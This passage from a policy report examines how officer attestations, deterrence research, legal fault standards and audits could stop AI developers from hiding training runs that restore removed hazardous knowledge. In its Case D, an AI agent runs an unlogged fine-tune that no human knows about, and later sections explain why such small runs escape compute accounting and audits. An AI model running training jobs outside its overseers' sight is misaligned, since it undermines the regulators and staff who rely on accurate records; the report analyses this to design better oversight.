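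The signer's decision still depends on the chance of discovery, how much they would pay to avoid prison, and their attitude to risk. Someone who would pay $30 million to stay out of prison would disclose the run even at a 20% chance of discovery. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a given percentage increase in punishment than to the same increase in the chance of conviction, while people who enjoy risk do the opposite. A cautious executive who dreads prison might therefore respond to a longer sentence more than the table suggests.

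A company could also offset part of the threat by increasing the signer's gain. A ProMarket article describes an analysis in which companies offset managers' personal liability by giving them a larger stake in the company's shares. If extra shares raised the signer's gain from $2 million to $3 million, hiding the run would again be profitable, even with a 40% chance of discovery.

A senior signer may be less likely to be convicted than a subordinate. Executives are 23% less likely to face criminal prosecution than other employees who commit similar white-collar crimes, according to research described by the Darden School of Business. The researchers attribute this gap to prosecutors choosing cases against executives carefully, because those cases take more work and stronger evidence.

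### Evidence on certainty and severity

Studies of ordinary crime also suggest that the chance of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013, and *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from NIJ, the US Justice Department's research arm, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than punishment. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people, and that making an already long sentence longer adds little or nothing.

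Some of his best evidence comes from sudden changes in the penalty. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than those of similar people with one, a moderate effect for such a heavy threat. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and began to face adult penalties.

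However, the certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay led many people to pay overdue court fines. A court can easily see whether a payment has arrived, but a regulator reading a list of 36 training runs has no comparable way to see that four others were left out.

Most of this research concerns street crime, and executives may behave differently. Nagin thinks an arrest alone can hurt more than the formal sentence because friends, family and employers react to it. Executives have more to lose from an arrest, so discovery would matter more to them.

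Direct evidence about companies is much weaker. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the US government does not measure corporate crime rates. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), law professor Samuel Buell accepts that nobody can therefore estimate how much prosecuting individuals deters corporate crime. He still finds it hard to dispute that executives fear prison far more than civil penalties.

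*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. In studies that compared companies at a single point in time, new laws had a modest deterrent effect. The review had too little data to calculate the effect of new laws on individuals, which is the effect that matters most for a personal attestation. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates such research, reports that punishment had no significant effect on companies across ten of the studies.

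*What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, was more encouraging for regulators. It found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), by the criminologist John Braithwaite, welcomed the analysis but noted that the underlying studies had limits for most of its tests. The findings fit the model, since inspections raise the chance of discovery, and they suggest that an attestation would work better alongside inspections than alone.

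Some executives may not weigh the threat against the gain. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who had studied under Becker, told ProMarket that he began his research on white-collar criminals with the cost-benefit model in mind. According to Fin24's *Why They Do It*, a review of his book, he found that the criminals had given little thought to the consequences, largely because they never felt that they were harming anyone. An officer who hides a fine-tune also has no visible victim. But Soltes studied people who had committed crimes, so his sample excluded anyone whom the threat of prison had deterred.

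### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

Researchers cannot count undetected frauds, but the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen gave them a way to estimate the number. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, reasoned that after the Enron scandal, journalists, investors and new auditors scrutinized Andersen's former clients more closely than they did other companies.

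The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then:

normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen clients caught

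For example, if 2% of the other companies and 6% of the Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one-third.

Researchers estimated that 33% of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They also estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The first assumption seems reasonable. Andersen's clients had shown no more signs of fraud than other companies before the scandal, and in 2004 to 2006, once the special attention had faded, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The second assumption is probably too strong, but if the new auditors missed some frauds, the normal detection rate is even lower than 33%. The definition of fraud is a bigger weakness. The researchers could not establish intent because the cases ended in settlements, and one of their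 measures counted corrections to accounts.

Important omissions, such as an undisclosed training run, may be harder to detect than false figures. Dyck and colleagues thought that even the scrutiny after Enron probably did not expose every case in which a company had failed to disclose something important.

### Why a run is easier to hide than money

Money usually leaves records with more than one organisation. A customer's books should show a purchase for every sale a company reports, and an auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash the company holds. The Italian food company Parmalat claimed to have $4.9 billion in a bank account that did not exist. The fraud came out after Parmalat had to change auditors under an Italian rule, according to *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005).

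Outside records help only if someone checks them, and nobody exposed Parmalat's missing account for years. But someone could at least have asked the bank. A training run changes numbers in the developer's own files, and nobody outside the company needs to keep a matching record. A run as small as the ones Che and colleagues used to restore hazardous biology knowledge to models could finish within minutes on a machine the company already owns.

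A hidden run can still leave traces, though each has limits.

| Trace | What it could show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage logs | A job ran on certain machines at a certain time | They may not show what the job did, and a small job is easy to miss in a large bill |
| A contractor's invoices and messages | Who did the training, and why | They exist only for outside work |
| Staff who know about the run | Its purpose, and any order to hide it | Somebody has to speak up |
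| The released model's answers | The model has dangerous knowledge | The original removal may simply have failed |
| A saved copy of the weights from the end of the removal | The released model has changed since | An investigator needs both versions |

The signer in Case A has the most to fear from these traces. The product team knows about the fine-tune, the staff who compiled the filing were ordered to omit it, and anyone who tests the released model may notice that it can answer virology questions. The company could plausibly blame a faulty removal method, since removals often fail, but the model's answers would still give an investigator reason to ask about later training. In Case B, the failed attempts left no mark on the released model, and the team discarded the resulting weights. The ledger entry and a few people's memories may be the only traces.

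Nobody has estimated what share of omitted runs would be discovered. If the share were one-third, as estimated for corporate fraud, the signer in the worked example would face an expected loss of about $2.3 million and would disclose the run. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss falls to $350,000. Deterring the signer at that rate through punishment alone would require a criminal penalty that felt like a loss of $175 million instead of $10 million, and no realistic sentence would be that severe.

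### Could attestation work without convictions?

Supporters of attestation can reply that it might change behaviour inside the company even if prosecutors never use it. An officer might ask more questions before signing. An employee who objects to a false filing might find it easier to refuse. A whistleblower would also have a clear false statement to report.

A knowledge qualifier weakens the argument about questions because it gives the officer little legal reason to learn more. The incentive is better if the officer must also state that someone has compared the list with the run ledger. The officer then has to arrange the comparison or lie about it, and any email reporting the result makes it easier to prove later what the officer knew, which raises k in the model.

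The HealthSouth case is some evidence that a certification can help staff who object. Lacey and colleagues recount the indictment's allegation that, after August 2002, some accounting staff and senior officers "balked" at making false entries and certifying false statements. Richard Scrushy then allegedly agreed to invent reasons for lower revenue so that the company could stop inflating its income. If that is true, the new certification gave his subordinates enough leverage to change the company's plan before anyone had been convicted. But they would still have been deceiving investors about why revenue had fallen, and the jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge.

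When someone refuses to sign, the company can also end up with a more compliant signer. Lacey and colleagues cite a newspaper report that more than 225 finance chiefs had left Fortune 500 companies in about three years. Many presumably left for ordinary reasons, and in a survey of finance executives, only about 40% blamed regulatory rules and staff cuts for making their working lives worse. Still, if the engineers most likely to object resign from an AI company, a false filing becomes easier to produce.

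The case for whistleblowers has better support. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part in detecting fraud, and that detection did not depend mainly on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

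Engineers have access to evidence of hidden runs, and an attestation would make that evidence easier to use. Without one, an engineer might have to persuade a regulator that a fine-tuning run was dangerous and that leaving it out made the filing misleading. If an officer has sworn that the filing lists every run, the engineer only needs to show that one is missing. To do that, the engineer must know what the filing contains, and may not if the company and the regulator keep it confidential.

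The number of people who know about a run could therefore matter more than the length of the prison sentence. Suppose five people know about the hidden fine-tune and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten people, it rises to about 40%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so their choices are not independent. AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses by doing work that once needed a team of engineers.

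Whistleblower rewards would be harder to arrange than in finance. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. A safety regulator with the same rule could not pay a reward for a single violation of California's SB 53, because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million.

### What forecasters expected in 2005

Few people tried to forecast how well the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications would deter fraud. Lacey and colleagues made a forecast in March 2005 by looking at an older law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Congress passed that law after companies such as the aircraft maker Lockheed used false accounts to hide bribes to foreign officials. It banned such bribes and required accurate records and internal controls.

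Lockheed later broke the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act by bribing an Egyptian legislator to win an aircraft order. In 1995 it paid $24.8 million in penalties, twice the $12.4 million profit it had made on the order. Becker's model suggests why a penalty of that size might not deter bribery. A company that keeps the profit and pays twice that amount when caught still gains on average if its chance of getting caught is below 50%. However, one repeat offender doesn't show that the law failed to deter other companies.

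Lacey and colleagues gave a mixed forecast for Sarbanes-Oxley. They saw superficial evidence of deterrence in a 14.7% fall in SEC enforcement actions, which they linked to the sight of executives in handcuffs, but they expected the effect to fade as memories of the arrests faded. They hoped Scrushy's trial would make the certification rules an effective deterrent, and thought decades of growing penalties should eventually leave fewer executives willing to take the risk.

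The jury acquitted Scrushy three months later, and prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with false certification since. The prediction that the fear would fade looks better. It fits the later finding that companies eventually went back to manipulating accruals as much as before, although that study did not measure fear. The fall in enforcement was always poor evidence, since it could also mean the SEC was finding less of the fraud.

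Even a small deterrent effect could have justified Sarbanes-Oxley. Dyck and colleagues calculated that the benefits of the whole Act would exceed its compliance costs if it reduced the share of large companies starting a fraud by one percentage point. They did not estimate whether it did.

### Which omissions could the threat prevent?

The threat can influence the signer in Case A, who knows about the fine-tune and chooses to hide it. Whether it would deter the signer depends on the size of the gain and on how many people and records could expose the run.

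Case B could be easier to deter, even though discovery is less likely, because the signer gains so little by leaving out the failed attempts. Suppose that listing them would cost the signer $5,000 in time and embarrassment, and that discovery would do $200,000 of damage to the signer's career. A 5% chance of discovery is then an expected loss of $10,000, so disclosure is the better choice even without the threat of prison. But a signer who honestly believes that the rules do not cover failed attempts will see no risk in omitting them.

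In Cases C and D, the signer never decides to hide anything. Prosecutors cannot prove knowledge that the signer did not have, so k should be zero and a longer sentence would have no effect. In Case C, the threat could influence a project manager who withheld the contractor's message on purpose, but not one who forgot it. In Case D, no person knew about the AI agent's run, so the threat could not have deterred anyone.

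The signers in those cases did choose not to check the ledger. A self-interested officer will check if the effort is worth making to avoid the career damage that an omission the officer missed might cause, including any bonus lost under a rule like section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley. The criminal threat could discourage an officer who suspects bad news from checking, because finding a hidden run would force a choice between a damaging disclosure and a crime.

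## How would an attestation have to be written to catch omitted runs?

An attestation can catch a run the signer has never heard of only if someone has to search for omitted runs first. The wording therefore has to cover the search as well as the list of runs. It also has to let an honest signer make a true statement when the company's records are poor.

### A model attestation

This draft would accompany a filing like the one in the virology example. Schedule 1 lists the runs, and Schedule 2 describes any gaps.

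1. I am in charge of the systems on which the company trains its models, and I can inspect every record named below.
2. Schedule 1 lists every training run in the company's run ledger that changed the weights of the model, or of any model descended from it, between the start date and the end date. It includes failed, interrupted and discarded runs, and runs that contractors or AI agents started.
3. The released weights came from the run marked "released" in Schedule 1, and their digital fingerprint matches the ledger.
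4. Before I signed, the people named in the attached report compared Schedule 1 with the ledger. They also searched job-scheduling records, computing bills, contractors' invoices and stored model files for runs missing from the ledger, and questioned the teams that work on the model. I have read their report.
5. I know of no other run that fits the description in clause 2, and of no reason to doubt the ledger, except as stated in Schedule 2.
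6. The company will report any error or omission in this filing to the regulator within four business days of discovering it.

Clause 1 prevents the company from choosing a signer who could not have checked.

Clause 2 sets the scope. A model is a descendant if its training started from the original model's weights or from another descendant's. The definition should also cover adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a model without altering the original ones. Otherwise a company could restore the virology knowledge with an adapter and truthfully report that it had not changed the model's weights. A single model is too narrow a subject because developers keep many versions, including internal research models, previews for partners and fine-tunes for particular customers, so an audit can clear the best-known version and miss a riskier one (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,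 *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

The start date should be the day the removal work began, and the end date should be only a few days before the signature. The list would still not cover a fine-tune done after the end date, so the regulator would need a new attestation before the company released any later version.

Each ledger entry should give every setting tried and its test result. In Case B, the engineers tried several removal settings in a single job, which takes up one line of the ledger. A regulator could not tell from that line how many attempts had failed.

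Clause 3 links the list to the released model through a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one weight changes. If a product team had fine-tuned the model without logging the job, the released file's fingerprint would not match the ledger. Compressing a model to make it run faster also changes the fingerprint, so the ledger has to record that step too.

Clause 4 concerns whether the search took place, which the signer must know. Clause 5 lets the signer admit known gaps, such as a week of logs lost in a server failure. New York's cybersecurity rule similarly lets firms admit that they did not fully comply instead of certifying falsely. A concealment charge requires a specific duty to disclose, which Clause 6 creates.

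### Two simpler wordings and their problems

A company's lawyers might prefer a promise to list "all material runs". That wording would let the signer in Case B escape liability, because if the signer honestly believed the failed attempts were unimportant, the statement would be a mistake rather than a lie.

In Case C, applying the same word requires a judgement that nobody can make, because no one has tested the model since the contractor fine-tuned it.

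A promise to list "all runs" removes this discretion, but an officer may be unable to sign it truthfully. An engineer may have fine-tuned a copy of the model on a desktop machine and told nobody. No officer at a large developer could rule that out, so a careful one might refuse to sign. Critics of California's SB 1047 similarly worried that officers would have to swear to things they could not know.

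The draft avoids both problems by splitting the promise between two clauses. Clause 2 has no knowledge qualifier and no exception for unimportant runs, but it covers only runs in the ledger, which staff can compare with the filing line by line. Clause 5 covers runs outside the ledger, but is limited to what the signer knows after the search.

### The FDA's one-sentence promise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already asks companies to certify that a technical filing omits nothing important. A company that wants to sell a medical device similar to one already on the market usually sends the agency a notification called a 510(k). In the FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, the signer certifies that they believe, "to the best of my knowledge", that the data are truthful and accurate and that "no material fact has been omitted". The signer must be a responsible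 person at the company, not an outside consultant who prepared the submission.

For training runs, that sentence would excuse Case B because of the word "material" and Cases C and D because of the knowledge qualifier. For some class III devices, the highest-risk category, the FDA rule in the eCFR also requires the company to certify that it has conducted a "reasonable search" of all information known or otherwise available about the device and similar ones. Clause 4 of the draft borrows this idea but lists the places searched, because honest people can disagree about what is reasonable.

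The FDA statement carries no criminal penalty of its own, but prosecutors can charge a knowing lie under section 1001. The FDA can also go to court to stop sales or seize devices. The Supreme Court held in *Buckman* (2001) that federal law blocks injured patients from bringing state-law claims that a company deceived the FDA.

The Acclarent prosecution shows how hard it can be to prove deceit about a device. The company had obtained clearance for a sinus implant as a spacer for use with saline, but prosecutors alleged that its executives had always intended it to deliver a steroid. In 2016 a Boston jury acquitted two of them of every felony charge, including fraud. It convicted them only of misdemeanours for distributing misbranded and adulterated devices, which did not require proof of intent to deceive.

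### Punishing an officer who did not know

The leading case on officers who lack knowledge, *United States v. Park* (1975), arose under the same law as those misdemeanours. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse the following year, and a second inspection in March 1972 found some improvement but also more contaminated food.

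Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had given responsibility for sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had done anything wrong himself.

The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three. It held that the food and drug law requires officers with the necessary authority to look for violations, correct them and put measures in place to prevent them. Prosecutors need to show only that the officer had the responsibility and power to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. This rule is now called the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

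Park was still liable even though he had relied on subordinates. Largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so the Philadelphia letter had warned him that the system was unreliable. The Court accepted that the duty was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect that much of people who choose to run businesses that affect public health. It left one defence, that the officer was "powerless" to prevent the violation. An officer who raises it must produce some evidence, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent the violation.

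Penalties under the doctrine can be much heavier than Park's. In 2015 a judge sentenced a father and son who ran an Iowa egg company to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak. Both had pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, and prosecutors had not shown that either knew the eggs were contaminated.

### Britain's named managers

British law has a standard between *Park* and actual knowledge. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can send an online service a binding demand for information, called an information notice. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance, and the company must tell that person they have been named.

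Under Part 7 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, a company commits an offence if it fails to comply with the notice, knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information, or destroys or alters records to keep them from Ofcom. Under section 110, the named manager is also guilty if he or she "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent the company's offence. The manager need not have known about the falsehood.

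Under section 113 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a manager whose company failed to comply can receive only a fine. The maximum rises to two years in prison if the company knowingly or recklessly gave false information, or deliberately destroyed records. Under Ofcom's 2025 guidance, incomplete answers can count as a failure to comply. If a similar law covered removal documentation, a manager could therefore be fined for a careless omission, and imprisoned if the company deliberately concealed information.

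Ofcom says in its guidance that it will decide case by case whether to ask a company to name a manager, weighing the company's compliance record against the burden on the company and the individual. When it does ask, it normally wants evidence that the manager has received the notice and acknowledged being named.

The published penalties over information requests are fines on companies. Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, describes a £20,000 fine in December 2025 for a file-sharing service that did not comply with a notice. Ofcom (2026) reports that a pornography provider had to pay £30,000 in September 2026 for failing to respond, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* cites a larger penalty of £1.875 million against TikTok for supplying wrong data about its safety controls, though that case arose under an earlier law.

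By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million in total, but only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) attributes the unpaid fines largely to small overseas companies with no British assets and expects larger firms to pay. When a member of Parliament asked how many companies the government had prosecuted under the Act, the minister's reply in March 2026 mentioned only investigations and fines, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026). These figures don't show how a court would judge a named manager.

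### Choosing a standard of fault

The signer in Case A, who ordered staff to hide the fine-tune, would be liable under any of the three standards. The table compares two signers who did not know that a run was missing.

| Standard | What makes the signer liable | Signer who never had the ledger checked | Signer whose careful search missed a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge (section 1001) | Knowing that the statement is false | Not liable | Not liable |
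| Reasonable inquiry (Online Safety Act) | Failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the omission | Liable | Not liable |
| Responsible corporate officer (*Park*) | Having the power to prevent the omission and failing to do so | Liable | Liable unless powerless |

*Park* liability may be justified because hazardous knowledge in a released model may endanger the public at least as much as the warehouse rats in that case. It would also remove any legal benefit from staying ignorant. But a signer who had done everything reasonable could still be convicted because a colleague mistyped a date. Such a signer would have little reason to spend more on searching. They would also have a strong reason to keep quiet after finding an old omission, because the offence would already be complete.

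A reasonable-inquiry standard fits removal documentation better than a knowledge standard because it rewards signers for doing the search that finds missing runs. Failing to meet it could bring fines or a ban from signing, with prison reserved for knowing lies. The two standards also overlap in the draft, because a signer who falsely states in clause 4 that a search took place has told a knowing lie, even if they never heard of a missing run.

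### Who should sign, and what if the list is wrong?

The head of the team that runs the training systems should be the main signer, because that person can understand the ledger and order a search. The chief executive should sign a second, shorter statement that this person had the staff, time and access to do the work, and that the chief executive knows of no omission. Sub-certifications from team leaders could support the search but should not replace the comparison with the ledger.

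The advocacy group ARI proposed several of these elements in August 2026 but did not combine them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law, would require each large developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Separately, developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, and file an extra report within four business days of a material change.

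The developer would face penalties for knowingly making false statements in those filings or for failing to keep the required records. It would be protected if it found and corrected its own errors in good faith, and it would not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. As written, the false-statement penalties apply to the developer but not to the named officer, and the filings cover automated research but not knowledge removal. Congress would have to extend both the penalties and the filings before the blueprint could deter an officer from signing an incomplete list of runs.

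The protection for good-faith correction is worth copying. Without it, a signer who learned after filing of the contractor's fine-tune in Case C might be tempted to keep quiet. The protection should end once an auditor, a whistleblower or the regulator has raised the omission. Otherwise, companies could wait to see whether anyone noticed before correcting it. It should never cover Case A, where the omission was deliberate.

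### Records and how long to keep them

For each run, the company should keep the ledger entry, the training data or an exact description of it, the settings, the test results, and fingerprints of the starting and resulting weights. It should also keep the search report and any messages about what to leave out. Neither staff nor AI agents should be able to edit an old entry without leaving a trace.

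ARI's blueprint does not set a retention period. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge under section 1001, which matches the retention period in New York's cybersecurity rule. For removal documentation, a five-year retention period should start when the company stops using the last descendant of the model, because a hidden run may be discovered only after somebody misuses a version that has been in use for years. A regulator should also be able to freeze records during an inquiry. Ofcom has a narrow power of this kind for the data of children who have died, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*.

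A large developer can afford to store weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so final copies from 40 runs would take up about 80 terabytes. Security is the greater problem, because a thief could take the copies from before the removal, which still contain the virology knowledge. The company could keep those copies offline. A regulator might let it delete the weights from failed attempts after an auditor had tested them and recorded their fingerprints.

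### What could an outside auditor check?

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit for the most advanced AI developers. The dates are forecasts they made in January 2026, and for the top two levels they assumed heavy investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Could it find undisclosed runs? | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | No | Already in use in early pilots |
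| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | No | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Major ones, if the company accounts properly for its computing power | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even relatively small ones | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word, including its attestations about training. Attestations therefore matter most where audits are weakest.

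In the virology example, however, an auditor would not need level 4, because all four missing runs are in the ledger. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to receive samples of training logs. If an auditor checked 10 random entries from the 40 in the ledger against the filing, the chance of finding at least one of the four missing runs would be about 70%, but the chance of finding the fine-tune in Case A would be only 25%. A computer can compare the whole ledger with the filing in seconds, so it would be better to do that and use sampling to check whether individual entries are accurate.

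Runs outside the ledger are much harder to find. Level 3 relies on compute accounting, tracking how a company uses its computing power and looking for use that it cannot explain. A developer with 1,000 AI chips has 720,000 chip-hours to account for over 30 days. A fine-tune that occupies eight chips for ten minutes uses about 1.3 chip-hours, or 0.0002% of the total. No realistic accounting system would detect that, and Brundage and colleagues' example of an audit conclusion for this level covers only runs above an agreed size.

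Auditors could still catch a small unlogged run if it changed the released model. At Level 2, they use statistical signatures of the model's behaviour to check that the model under audit is the one the company has deployed. Combined with the fingerprint in clause 3, this check could expose a last-minute fine-tune even without a record of the job. It would not catch failed runs that did not affect the released model.

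An audit's reliability also depends on the auditor's independence. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under several recent proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. ARI proposes paying the fees through a fund that the regulator controls. For level 3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would discourage it from withholding the ledger.

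### Objections to personal liability

A company could have an expendable manager sign the form and take the blame. The Online Safety Act partly guards against this by requiring the named manager to have a significant role in the relevant decisions, and by giving a defence to anyone who was not told they had been named, but the company still chooses whom to name. Having the chief executive sign as well would make it harder to shift the risk to a subordinate, and prosecutors could charge anyone who deliberately gave the signer a false list.

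Others worry that officers who are liable for what they know will avoid finding out more. That is a fair criticism of the FDA's sentence, but under the draft a signer could not safely skip the search. A signer could still choose investigators who would not look very hard, but the attached report would at least show where they had looked, so an auditor could repeat their work.

Signers who fear liability might also list thousands of trivial jobs. Such a list takes little work to prepare if software exports it from the ledger, and the regulator can sort it by date, data or test result. The company should keep the full list and add a short account of the runs it considers important. If the list were still too long, the regulator could exempt jobs whose weights nobody had saved or tested. The failed attempts in Case B would stay on the list because the engineers tested them before deleting the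 weights.

Good candidates may refuse a job that carries a risk of prison. The Court in *Park* answered that nobody has to accept a position of authority, which is true but does not help a company recruit. Schedule 2 is more practical because it lets an officer who doubts the records describe the problem instead of swearing that there is none. If a qualified person still refuses to sign, the refusal gives the regulator useful information about the ledger.

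Finally, the company might pay the signer's fines or buy insurance against them. Only the signer can serve a prison sentence or a professional ban, but it takes a specific rule to stop the company from covering fines. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, forbids firms to pay the penalties it imposes on their staff or to insure against them. A law on removal documentation could do the same and still let companies pay for a signer's legal defence, without which few people would sign. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory insurance for a different purpose, which is to put insurers' own money at stake when they assess a developer's risks. Insurers might then want to see the run ledger before setting a price.

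### Cases A to D under the draft

In Case A, the signer would have to lie several times. Schedule 1 would omit a fine-tune that is in the ledger, and the search team would find the gap when it compared the two. The signer would then have to suppress or falsify the team's report, which would create more witnesses. If the product team had kept the fine-tune out of the ledger, the released model's fingerprint would not match any ledger entry unless somebody forged one. A determined group could still do all of this, but a prosecutor would have much better evidence of what the signer knew.

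The signer in Case B could no longer leave out the failed attempts on the grounds that they were unimportant, because clause 2 explicitly mentions failed and discarded runs. Omitting them after reading that clause would be a knowing false statement. Most signers in this position would probably list them.

In Case C, the comparison with the ledger would reveal the contractor's fine-tune even though the project manager never reported it. The regulator could then ask the company to test whether the run had restored any virology knowledge. A signer who skipped the comparison but signed clause 4 would be guilty of lying about the search. If the contractor had trained the model on its own computers, the search could find the run only through an invoice or somebody's answer to a question.

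The AI agent's run in Case D would be discovered in the same way. But if the agent had used a machine that the scheduling software did not monitor, there would be no ledger entry, invoice or human witness, and the job might be too small to notice in a computing bill. A signer who had searched properly would have told the truth in every clause and would be liable, if at all, only under *Park*. Unless the run had changed the released weights, finding it would probably take the kind of continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026.
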